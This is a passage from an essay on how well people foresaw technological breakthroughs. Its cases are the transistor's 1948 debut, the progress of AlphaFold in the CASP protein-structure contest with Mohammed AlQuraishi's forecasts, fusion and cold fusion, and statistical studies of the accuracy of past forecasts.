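According to History of Computer Communications, Bell told the armed services about the transistor only a week before it told the public, so that the services could not block its release. Bell's managers evidently thought the services might find the device important enough to keep secret.

On 30 June 1948 Bell held a press conference in New York, where reporters heard a radio that used transistors in place of all its tubes. According to PBS, the presentation was long and technical, and the speakers said little about the transistor's uses except that it could probably replace the vacuum tube.

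The New York Times gave the transistor four and a half inches at the bottom of page 46, according to the Associated Press' *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched* (1987). The item ran at the end of a regular column of radio news, and its opening sentence, quoted by the IT History Society, described the device as having "several applications in radio". The placement shows how an editor ranked the story that evening, but it is poor evidence of what engineers thought.

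Other coverage was more enthusiastic. A headline collected by Blattenberger said that a local man's invention "Could Revolutionize Radio". Time's *Little Brain Cell* said the device could do many of the jobs of tubes without their faults. In September, *The Transistor* (1948), an article in the trade magazine *Electronics*, predicted that transistors would "undoubtedly replace conventional electron tubes in a wide range of applications". It named hearing aids, portable radios and large computers, whose thousands of hot tubes made it hard to pack the parts closely. QST predicted that amateurs would have little use for transistors but that telephone amplifiers and computers would use them.

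Specialists saw within three months that the transistor was important because it could replace many tubes. They were less likely to foresee how far electronics would spread once amplifiers and switches became tiny and cheap. Bray (1997) wrote that the consequences were far greater than anyone could have envisioned.

### Which doubts were sound

By 1948 nobody could call a solid amplifier impossible, so sceptics questioned whether it would be useful. The main limits were well known.

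| Doubt | The early transistor | Reason to expect improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Appreciably more than a tube | Bell saw no apparent reason why further work could not reduce it |
| Power | About 25 milliwatts | Two or more could work together |
| Frequency | Up to about 10 million cycles a second | Closer contacts would shorten the holes' journey |
| Fragility | Delicate metal points | Junction transistors did away with the points |
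| Cost | No price in 1948, and still expensive in the early 1950s | Makers had not yet mechanised production |

The frequency limit shows how a doubt could be right about the existing device but wrong about what the technology could become. *The Transistor* reported that holes took just under a ten-millionth of a second to cross the gap between the contacts. A signal above about 10 million cycles a second would go through a full cycle before the holes arrived, which ruled out very high frequency radio at the time. But the limit depended on the width of the gap and the speed of the holes, and the article noted that some holes could move 10 to 100 times faster.

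*Electronics* predicted that transistors would last many thousands of hours, but the early Type A transistors were fragile and did not last that long, according to Burgess (2011). Its editors also thought a transistor should cost no more to make than a germanium diode, which manufacturers could buy in bulk for 53 cents. But makers had trouble producing transistors that behaved alike, and many failed their tests, which kept transistors scarce and expensive.

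Anyone who doubted that the point-contact transistor, the type with metal points, would displace the tube was right. According to Riordan and Hoddeson, it had almost no commercial impact in its first ten years. Only Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, seriously tried to make it in quantity.

Bell's engineers made the first practical junction transistor in April 1950. Shockley had been content with germanium made up of many small crystals, but his colleague Gordon Teal realised that charges survived 20 to 100 times longer in a single large crystal. Bell announced the junction transistor in July 1951 (Deffree, *Bell Labs announces junction transistor, July 1951*). The new device removed one of the best reasons for doubt, yet in April 1952 *Radio & Television News* still considered it highly improbable that transistors would replace the vacuum tube.

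Tube makers said much the same. E. W. Engstrom, head of research at RCA, said in the early 1950s that the company did not expect the transistor to supplant the tube "any more than radio replaced the phonograph". He thought tube sales were almost certain to grow, according to RCA's magazine, *Radio Age*. RCA sold tubes, so it had a reason to reassure customers. But it was preparing for the change it played down in public. Its laboratory had started eight applied research projects in 1948, three of them on "crystal amplifiers", according to *RCA History*. Engstrom could still have been right for some years, since transistors did not replace tubes in computer design until about 1957.

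The armed services had more reason to want transistors soon, because military aircraft carried more and more tubes. Early in 1952, aircraft engineers listened intently as a Bell engineer described the latest progress, according to Time's *The Versatile Midgets*. Because transistors saved weight and space, an aircraft designer could justify paying more for them than any radio maker would.

### The licences of 1951 and 1952

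Bell taught military contractors about the transistor at a meeting in September 1951. In April 1952 it held a course on making transistors for about 40 companies, each of which had paid $25,000 in advance for a licence. Bell's willingness to share the transistor does not show that it undervalued the invention, because the US government's 1949 antitrust case against AT&T's manufacturing arm gave the company a good reason to share it.

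Like the lighting company's $20,000, the fee implies only a low minimum for the buyers' confidence. If a successful transistor business was worth $1 million to a buyer, the fee was worth paying even if the buyer put the chance of success at only 2.5%. Bell also counted the fee towards later royalties. A tube maker might have paid simply as insurance.

Texas Instruments bought one of the licences. Its former head, Patrick Haggerty, recalled in 1980 that the transistor's importance had been "by no means obvious in 1948 and 1949 and 1950". The low price of a licence is consistent with his recollection. But his account also makes his company's decision look bolder, and *Electronics* had predicted in 1948 that the transistor would have far-reaching effects.

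## Protein structure prediction, 2012 to 2022

Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have tested their methods in a public contest every two years since 1994. The results show how good the methods were at each date, and no comparable series of measurements exists for flight, fission or the transistor. The contest doesn't record what anyone expected. The best evidence of expectations comes from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who published a forecast in December 2018 and explained two years later why he deserved no credit for it.

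A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only after it folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and require very expensive equipment. The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel speech that the order alone should determine the shape, according to DeepMind (2020), the Google-owned company that made the prediction program AlphaFold. If he was right, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the order, but there are too many possible shapes for it to try them all. An estimate quoted in Freethink's *DeepMind AI cracks the code of protein structures* puts the number at 1 followed by 300 zeroes.

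### The contest and its score

The contest is called CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that laboratories tell them about structures that have just been solved, or soon will be, and are not yet public. Competing groups receive only the amino acid sequences and usually have three weeks to send back predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Some targets resemble proteins of known shape, which predictors can use as templates. The hardest targets have no detectable resemblance to any known structure, and predicting them is called free modelling.

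The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and check one carbon atom in each amino acid. As training material from the Belgian research institute VIB explains, they count the percentage of these atoms that lie within set distances of their true positions. The distances are 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the score is the average of the four percentages:

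GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 30% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 55% within 2, 80% within 4 and 95% within 8, the score is 260/4, or 65.

By AlQuraishi's rules of thumb, a random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape scores about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape scores about 70. Above 90, the small details are right too. The organisers also consider a prediction that scores around 90 to be about as accurate as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

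Structure prediction can be called solved at either of two main thresholds. AlQuraishi proposed calling gross topology, the overall path of the chain, solved at a mean score of about 85. The threshold for full detail is a score above 90 for most targets. An older, looser standard requires only that a prediction get the fold right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the best predictions of 2018 had already met this standard for most targets, which would put the breakthrough two years before the usual date.

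### The signals up to 2018

The best scores in free modelling hardly moved for roughly ten years before the 2012 contest, as AlQuraishi (2018) recounted in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. Progress was just as slow in predicting which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein, which predictors often tried to work out first. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, about 20% of predictors' most confident predictions of contacts between distant parts of the chain were correct from 2000 to 2014. Crow wrote in *Go with the fold* that the organisers were close to abandoning the contest until 2014, when David Baker's group in Seattle made great progress.

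The flat decade ended because of an idea from the 1990s called co-evolution. Suppose a negatively charged amino acid and a positively charged one are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the first one positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may not fold unless the second becomes negative. Amino acids that touch therefore tend to change together as a protein evolves. A program can compare the same protein across many species, find the positions that change together and infer that they are close in the folded protein.

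The method often needs 100,000 to a million related sequences. Its inventors could test it only in simulations until biologists had sequenced enough proteins, and it began to work on real proteins around 2010. The growth of the sequence databases was public, so anyone who knew about the method had a reason to expect improvement while the contest scores were still flat. In 2014 the scores rose only slightly, because most of the hardest targets had few known relatives. They rose substantially in 2016, when the accuracy of contact predictions reached almost 50%.

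Also in 2016, Jinbo Xu's group applied deep neural networks to contact prediction. Earlier co-evolution methods had produced a grid of scores, one for each pair of amino acids. Xu's network processed the whole grid at once and predicted contacts more accurately. AlQuraishi later called this the closest the field had come to an "ImageNet moment", a reference to the 2012 contest in which deep learning first beat older methods at recognising images.

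The signal was easy to miss in 2016. The organisers attribute that year's jump in contact accuracy to better statistics of the traditional kind. AlQuraishi thought deep learning had mattered more, but acknowledged in *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), a letter in the journal *Bioinformatics*, that the group with the best structures in 2016 had made little use of it. An observer who looked only at the final rankings would have seen almost nothing of Xu's method, because it was not ready in time to affect the predicted shapes.

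DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, and AlphaFold came first in free modelling. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blogger's notes on AlQuraishi's post, reports that the mean score in that category rose from 40 to about 58. AlQuraishi put the gain at about 1.8 times the recent average gain, or "two CASPs in one". The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly the usual amount.

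AlQuraishi also offered an explanation for the double step. Xu's group had begun predicting the distances between amino acids, which are more informative than whether they touch. Zhang's group still used contacts but had better software for turning them into a shape. Nobody had combined the two advances because competing groups kept their methods secret until each contest ended. AlphaFold gained about as much as the two advances together by turning its predicted distances into a smooth landscape in which a simple program could find the lowest point.

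AlQuraishi thought that AlphaFold's lead was partly a one-off and that some people had left the meeting too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once".

### What AlQuraishi wrote in 2018

He wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, gross topology might count as solved in "two CASPs, i.e. four years", with a mean score of about 85. But he immediately added that "we have no real reason to believe that it will", at least without new conceptual breakthroughs.

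A rough calculation shows how much AlphaFold had changed the outlook. If its 18-point gain was 1.8 times the usual gain, the usual gain was 10 points per contest. At that rate, the mean score would have risen from 40 in 2016 to 85 in about 2025, four and a half contests later. Starting from 58 in 2018, reaching 85 in two contests required 13.5 points per contest, which is more than the usual gain but less than AlphaFold had just achieved. Another 18-point gain would have brought the mean to 76 in 2020.

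He gave no probability that the trend would hold. If he thought the score could not reach 85 by 2022 unless it did, his probability for 85 by 2022 was at most his probability that the trend would hold. "No real reason to believe" might suggest he gave the trend a 20% chance. But later in the same post he wrote that there were "compelling reasons to argue either way", which sounds more like 50%, and that a solution was "conceivable within ~5 years".

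He was more pessimistic elsewhere in the post. On a stricter version of the score, the field was much further from a solution. Designing drugs needs an accuracy of about 1 ångström where the drug binds, and he could not tell whether the field had made any progress towards that. Predicting a shape from a single sequence, without data from related proteins, "could just as well be 20 years out".

In the journal letter of May 2019, he called the problem "far from solved" and said a mean of 85 was conceivable in about five years, or around 2024. A historian who found only the letter would therefore put his predicted date more than a year later than one who found only the post. He may not have changed his mind, since both texts use round numbers.

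### What he wrote in 2020

On 30 November 2020 CASP announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had solved the structure prediction problem for many proteins. Its median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, according to Freethink. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written that December, AlQuraishi reported that AlphaFold 2 had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. He had worried that the targets might have been easy that year, but the organisers measured their difficulty and found them harder than in the previous few contests.

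People on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as a correct prediction. He replied, "I most certainly had not!" In 2018 he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 reached 1.6 in 2020. He had never written down when he expected full detail, but he now recalled thinking it would take another ten years, until the late 2020s. He added that he might even have called it impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms.

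A historian with only the 2018 post could easily agree with people on Twitter. The post's forecast of 85 was for the hardest targets, so it should be compared with the score of 87.0 on those targets, not with 92.4. On that reading, a specialist predicted roughly the right score but expected it two years too late. A careless historian would also leave out the forecast's condition and report that the specialist had predicted a solution by 2022.

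A reader who had only the 2020 post would think the same specialist was completely unprepared. He expected fully detailed predictions around 2028, and they came eight years early. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid," he wrote.

The two posts are compatible because they are mostly about different thresholds. In December 2018 AlQuraishi thought gross topology might be solved by about 2022, though he gave no probability. His post from that month also suggests he expected full detail later, but it gives no date. "The late 2020s" is a recollection, so a historian should record it as one.

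This recollection is more reliable than most. He wrote it two years after the belief it describes, and hindsight bias would have led him to claim more foresight, not less. He was also turning down praise. But he wrote it within days of a shock, which may have made his earlier expectations seem more mistaken than they were.

By 2020, his memory of the written forecast had shifted slightly. He described it as a median between 70 and 90 by 2022, but he had written a mean of about 85. He also left out his doubt that the trend would continue. Both changes make the original forecast look safer than it was, even though he was trying to disown it.

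He underestimated AlphaFold 2 even after hearing that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved. He guessed that its median score was about 80. At that score, progress he had expected to take four years would have taken two.

### Why the trend failed as a guide

AlQuraishi's forecast was roughly right for the field apart from DeepMind. He noted that the next best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the rest of the field had also overtaken the 2018 version of AlphaFold. The surprise came from DeepMind alone, and evidence of what its team expected between the two contests would be in internal documents and messages. AlQuraishi competed in 2018 and knew the field from the inside, but he was not in the inner circle for AlphaFold 2.

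DeepMind had substantially changed its method. The first AlphaFold summarised the related sequences as statistics about pairs of amino acids and used these to predict the distances between amino acids. A separate program then found the structure from those distances. AlphaFold 2 worked from the sequences themselves, repeatedly recalculated how much weight to give each one, and produced the structure directly. Because a single network did all of this, DeepMind could train every part of it to improve the final structure.

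AlQuraishi had built the first program that learned the whole task in this way. It did badly in 2018, partly because it used much less information about related proteins and partly because the contest's software rejected its raw predictions for having physically impossible angles. One part of the breakthrough was therefore public two years earlier, but its results gave little reason to expect it to succeed.

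Contact scores also did not foreshadow the 2020 jump in the accuracy of whole structures. The accuracy of contact predictions had risen from about 20% to 70% in the four years to 2018, but it did not improve in 2020. Groups had put their effort into predicting distances instead. Someone using contacts to measure progress would have concluded that the field had stalled.

AlQuraishi explained his mistake by saying that nobody had known how to solve the problem. Engineers facing a hard problem usually know what pieces they need and can estimate the work. Before AlphaFold 2, he wrote, solving protein structure prediction could have taken a year, a decade or a century, and it turned out to be easier than the specialists thought.

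### What other people expected

In 2008 the CASP organisers added a category for refining rough predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the organisers had believed only methods based on the physics of atoms could reach atomic accuracy, and that this assumption seems to have been wrong. Because this explanation came 13 years after the category was added, a historian would want to check it against the 2008 announcement. AlQuraishi's remark about physics suggests that the belief was still common in 2018.

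Players of Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins by hand, discussed the 2018 result in a forum thread started by Susume (2018), *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*. The blogger automatic-ally wrote about it on 21 December 2018. The organisers' plans for the next contest are in CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment*.

Three more statements came after the 2020 result. A doctoral student wrote one in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, and the structural biologist Janet Thornton made another at a press conference. The third is from *AI makes huge progress predicting how proteins fold*, an article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

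| When written | Who | Expectation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A Foldit player | Machine learning "still has ways to go", but a new era is possible | Real-time record |
| December 2018 | automatic-ally | About two more such jumps to a perfect score, but "a long way to go" | Real-time record |
| Before the 2020 contest | CASP organisers | Hoped to explore deep learning further for groups of proteins that bind together | Real-time record |
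| After the 2020 result | Oxford student | Several more years of work before anything close to a solution | Recollection, supported by choice of PhD topic |
| After the 2020 result | Thornton | Was beginning to think nobody would solve it in her lifetime | Recollection |
| After the 2020 result | ASBMB | Seemed likely to frustrate chemists for "many decades" | Recollection of general opinion |

The recollections are much more pessimistic than the records, perhaps partly because the two refer to different dates. The ASBMB article describes how things looked "before deep learning came along", which could mean 2012 as easily as 2019, and Thornton did not say when she had begun to lose hope. Neither shows that specialists in 2019 expected to wait decades, and AlQuraishi's two texts from 2018 and 2019 show that at least one did not. *Go with the fold* reports that some researchers thought a solution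 might come "pretty soon", which would be valuable evidence of optimism if it was published before November 2020.

The student's choice of topic is better evidence than the student's memory, since someone who expected a solution within a year would probably not have started a PhD on the problem. But a PhD lasts only a few years and its skills carry over to other work, so the choice is weak evidence of whether the student expected a solution in five years or thirty. The Foldit thread is even weaker evidence. In it, a staff member discussed which future CASP categories the players might win, which suggests that nobody there thought the main problem was nearly solved.

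Forecasting websites should provide better evidence, because they store each forecast with its date. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, the page for *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) links to a question on whether there will be a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. The forecast for that question stands at 99%, but it includes what forecasters learned in November 2020, so it doesn't show what they believed beforehand. A historian needs the community's forecast from the day before the announcement.

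### A confident forecast that failed

In December 2021, a year after AlphaFold 2's success, Metaculus asked whether a company owned by Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, would win the main category of the 2022 contest. The community of 127 forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but no Alphabet company won.

An essay on Metaculus from about the same time gave only 40%. Its author thought that an Alphabet entry would probably win, but that the company had already got the publicity it needed and might prefer to demonstrate something more practical. The chance of a win is

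P(win) = P(enter) × P(win if entered).

The essay's author put the chance that Alphabet would enter at about 50%, so the overall forecast of 40% implies about an 80% chance of winning if it entered. An overall forecast of 90% required at least a 90% chance of entry, even if Alphabet was certain to win once it entered. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest. On this one question, the community's Brier score was 0.81 and the author's was 0.16.

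The forecasters misjudged what a company would choose to do, not the technology. Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) reported from that year's contest that other researchers were building on AlphaFold's success.

The essay also pointed out that another improvement as large as the last one was hardly possible, because scores were already near the top of the scale. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* later described predicting the fold of a single protein domain, a section that folds on its own, as "nearly solved". Five years after AlphaFold 2 was published, couteiral wrote in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that one would expect such a breakthrough to start a run of further gains, but that this had not happened.

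## Which signals gave warning, and who read them correctly

Warning signs preceded all four breakthroughs. The table lists facts that could have changed people's expectations, when each became visible, and who acted on it.

| Case | Signal | Visible from | Who could see it | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Engines were light enough for a fixed-wing machine | 1894 | Any engineer | Chanute, Langley and the Wrights |
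| Flight | Langley's models flew under power | May 1896 | Anyone who followed the news | A US Army and Navy board, in 1898 |
| Flight | The Wrights' glider needed little power | December 1902 | The Aeronautical Society and its readers | The Wrights |
| Fission | Noddack suggested that uranium might have broken apart | September 1934 | Readers of a chemistry journal, and Fermi's group | Nobody |
| Fission | Splitting uranium released neutrons | March 1939 | Physicists in New York and Paris, then the whole field | Szilard, Fermi and Joliot |
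| Fission | A bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235, not tons | Spring 1940 | A few people in Britain | The British government |
| Fission | American specialists stopped publishing | Mid-1940 | Anyone with a good library | Flerov, in 1942 |
| Transistor | A crystal generated radio waves | 1924 | Readers of *Radio News* | Gernsback, who promoted it to amateurs |
| Transistor | Germanium near a metal point resisted current less than theory predicted | Early 1947 | Physicists at Purdue | Nobody before Bell succeeded |
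| Proteins | Sequence databases were large enough to use co-evolution | About 2010 | Any specialist | Several university groups |
| Proteins | DeepMind won by an unusual margin | December 2018 | Anyone who followed CASP | Rival groups, which had overtaken that version by 2020 |

Outsiders could have learned of nine of these eleven signals within a few months, so most of the people who were surprised had access to the evidence. They either missed it or did not think it changed the odds. But these signals are easier to pick out from the noise in hindsight.

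### Why four successes prove little

A signal that came before every breakthrough may also have come before most failures. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = (share of breakthroughs with the signal) / (share of failures with the signal).

Suppose a well-funded new team appeared before 4 of 4 surprises and 40 of 50 failures. This signal would be only 1.25 times as common before surprises as before failures (100% versus 80%). A forecaster who sees the signal multiplies the odds of an advance by that ratio. If the advance had a 10% chance, its odds would rise from 1:9 to 1.25:9, a chance of about 12%. If only 5 of the 50 failures had shown the signal, the ratio would be 10 and the chance would rise to about 53%.

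Even the score of 4 out of 4 is weak evidence, because a signal that precedes only half of all breakthroughs will precede four in a row one time in 16. Its true ratio in this example would be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so it would count slightly against a breakthrough.

A very common signal can be more useful when it is missing. If a signal precedes 95% of breakthroughs and 80% of failures, then 5% of breakthroughs and 20% of failures lack it, so its absence cuts the odds of a breakthrough to a quarter of what they were.

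Combining signals is also risky because they can overlap. Three independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by eight. But funders often pay for a project because they have seen a demonstration, so counting both the funding and the demonstration partly counts the same evidence twice.

### Advances that came late or never

Controlled fusion power is the best-known example of an advance that experts expected too soon. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that someone would find a way to control it within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's Harwell laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine there called ZETA had produced fusion by heating gas. The laboratory withdrew the claim in May. When Bhabha's two decades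 ended in 1975, no machine had released more energy from fusion than it used.

Some forecasters were more cautious. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a correct prediction, made at least ten years ahead, that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

Cold fusion seemed much closer. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion at room temperature in a jar of water made with a heavy form of hydrogen. Fleischmann said in the press release that it would be relatively easy to turn this into a technology for heat and power. In April, Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research. By 1 May, eight of nine leading speakers at a physics meeting in Baltimore considered the claim dead.

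Some hope survived for decades. Metaculus later asked whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a similar effect by the end of 2018. Two named people would judge the answer, and three named physicists would settle any disagreement, which is a sensible way to handle such a vague threshold.

More comparison cases come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of judges rate how the list turned out. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the lowest ratings went to human hibernation, mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Kahn and Wiener also expected fast-breeder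 reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, to be widespread in the 1980s and 1990s, but only a few countries built any.

### Testing the signals

A working example in nature proves that something is physically possible, but it gives almost no indication of when people will achieve it. Two of the four breakthroughs had this signal, since birds fly and proteins fold by themselves, but nobody knew of a natural chain reaction or transistor. At least two of the failures had the signal too, since the Sun runs on fusion and bears hibernate.

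Partial demonstrations also came before failures. The United States blasted an enormous crater with a nuclear explosive in 1962, five years before Kahn and Wiener forecast that such explosives would be useful. How well a demonstration works is also a poor guide. Korzekwa (2022) points out in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a successful technology is usually terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks.

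A demonstration was a more useful warning if it removed an obstacle that specialists had named beforehand and if other people could repeat it. In 1894 Chanute named balance as the main obstacle to flight, and the Wrights' 1902 glider largely solved that problem. In January 1939 physicists wanted to know whether fission released neutrons, and three groups soon found that it did. ZETA and cold fusion also seemed to remove the main obstacle, but neither result held up when checked.

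A measured rate of improvement helps if people know what level they need to reach. Chanute knew roughly how light an engine had to be, so he could see that engines were already good enough. Fusion researchers also knew their target, and between the late 1960s and the 1990s they improved a combined measure of temperature, density and confinement time more than a thousandfold. But they had started so far below the target that this was not enough for a power station. Fission had no rate of improvement to measure, because nobody was trying to split uranium.

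Independent near misses are hard to recognise in advance. The Purdue measurement was merely puzzling until Bell announced the transistor. Apparent independent support can also be a mistake. In April 1989 researchers at Georgia Tech reported neutrons from cold fusion, then withdrew the claim within days because heat had affected their detector.

Money and secrecy show that somebody thinks an advance would matter. DeepMind and Bell put large resources into their problems, but so did Langley, the governments that paid for fusion and the state of Utah. Flerov correctly inferred secret work from missing papers, but governments also kept much of their fusion research secret until 1958, and it has led to no power station.

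Impossibility arguments deserve a closer look when they rest on one unchecked premise. Newcomb assumed a large flying machine had to be a scaled-up copy of a small one. Most physicists in 1939 assumed nobody could separate enough uranium-235, without working out how much was enough. Superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are another example. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts that physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1987, researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

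But arguments that rest on an unchecked premise are sometimes right. Nuclear physicists objected that if fusion had produced the heat Fleischmann and Pons reported, the neutrons would have killed them. The physicists were assuming that fusion inside a metal releases the same particles as fusion anywhere else. Believers in cold fusion disputed that assumption, but it held up. An unchecked premise is therefore a reason to do the calculation, as Frisch and Peierls did, but not to expect a breakthrough.

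Korzekwa adds that experts usually disagree about what will work right up until somebody succeeds. For example, few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. But Korzekwa's examples are mostly successes, and experts also disagreed about fusion. Korzekwa gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns in the essay is mostly wrong.

Nobody has counted these signals across a fair sample of failures, so none of them has a measured likelihood ratio. A repeated result that removes an obstacle specialists had already named would probably have the highest ratio. Examples in nature, funding and secrecy would probably have ratios close to 1.

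### What large samples of forecasts show

Several researchers have avoided relying on famous cases by checking large batches of old forecasts, whether or not they came true. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers predictions by Americans, 1,556 in all, including some about social and political change, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tests whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method and time span, affected its accuracy. Mullins, one of those colleagues, later applied the same approach to forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory,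 examines what writers in the 1990s expected of weapons and equipment by 2020.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556, from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100, from 1967 | Eight judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
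| Mullins | 435, of which 128 concerned technology | Happened close to the predicted year | 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s | A working version existed somewhere by 2020, with part marks allowed | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues accepted an error of up to 30% of the forecast's time span, so for a forecast made in 1990 about 2020, the event had to happen between 2011 and 2029. If the technology arrived in 2005, they would have marked the forecast wrong, while Kott and Perconti would have marked it right. The date rule also led Mullins to mark a true forecast wrong by 13 years. The forecast, made in 1975, named the antennas that would make up the deep-space stations of 1985, but those antennas were already there in 1972.

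Kott and Perconti made other generous choices. They turned statements such as "possible if research succeeds" into plain predictions, but left out forecasts too vague to judge. Their ten judges, all senior Army technologists, worked from public sources and had to guess what some forecasters had meant.

The choice of forecasts affects the success rate as much as the rule for scoring them does. Mullins used the same 30% rule as Fye and colleagues, but found that 37% of technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead succeeded, compared with their 14%. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents for Mullins and favoured careful work written for serious readers, which may explain the difference. The forecasts may also have been easier, but nobody can check that without a baseline.

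### Field, timing and expertise

The studies agree most clearly that forecasts about computing tended to be more accurate than forecasts about other subjects. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy of 87% for sensing, computing and communication, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others in the sample that Fye and colleagues used. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue.

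Timing is harder to predict. According to their abstract, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this comparison leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because an event that never happens has no date to compare.

Mullins found almost the same success rate for forecasts ten years ahead (34%), 11 to 20 years ahead (33%) and more than 20 years ahead (36%). But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so the similar rates do not mean that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

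Extrapolated numerical trends also did better than expert opinion in that study, at 48% against 16%. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the comparison may reflect that report more than experts in general. An earlier extension of the Fye study checked 1,055 forecasts and also found that numerical trends did best, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

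In Wise's study, specialists were at most slightly more accurate than other forecasters. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical knowledge and unrelated to knowledge of the particular field. Armstrong, describing the same study, reports that people with experience in the field did slightly better. Armstrong's wider review concluded that a little expertise improves forecasts of change but that more adds almost nothing.

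Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts supports the same conclusion. On questions mostly three to five years ahead, experts' probabilities differed from how often events happened by about 16 percentage points, judging by the scores Open Philanthropy quotes. For people forecasting outside their own subject, the gap was about 14 points. The two groups were equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

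These results are compatible with the finding that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. Fye and colleagues compared methods, such as asking experts and extending trends, whereas Wise and Tetlock compared people with more and less knowledge of a subject. Asking experts can work reasonably well even if a well-read outsider would have given similar answers.

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts suffered more from overconfidence than from ignorance. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the claims on their list. They described a second list, of less likely innovations, as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each item 90% and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25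 for answering 50% every time.

All of these studies start with existing forecasts, so they cannot count the surprises that nobody predicted. In 1937, for example, there was no forecast of fission to score. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the subjectivity of their judges, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it never thought about.

### How often progress jumps

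The research group AI Impacts looked for surprises in measurements instead of forecasts. It expressed the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Grace's 2020 summary covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events each clearly advanced at least one trend by more than a century of progress at once.

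Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Reaching that level would have taken about 5,600 years if explosive power had kept doubling every 500 years, or about three million years if it had kept rising by the same amount each year. The jump is huge either way, but its size in years of earlier progress depends heavily on which trend the researcher extends.

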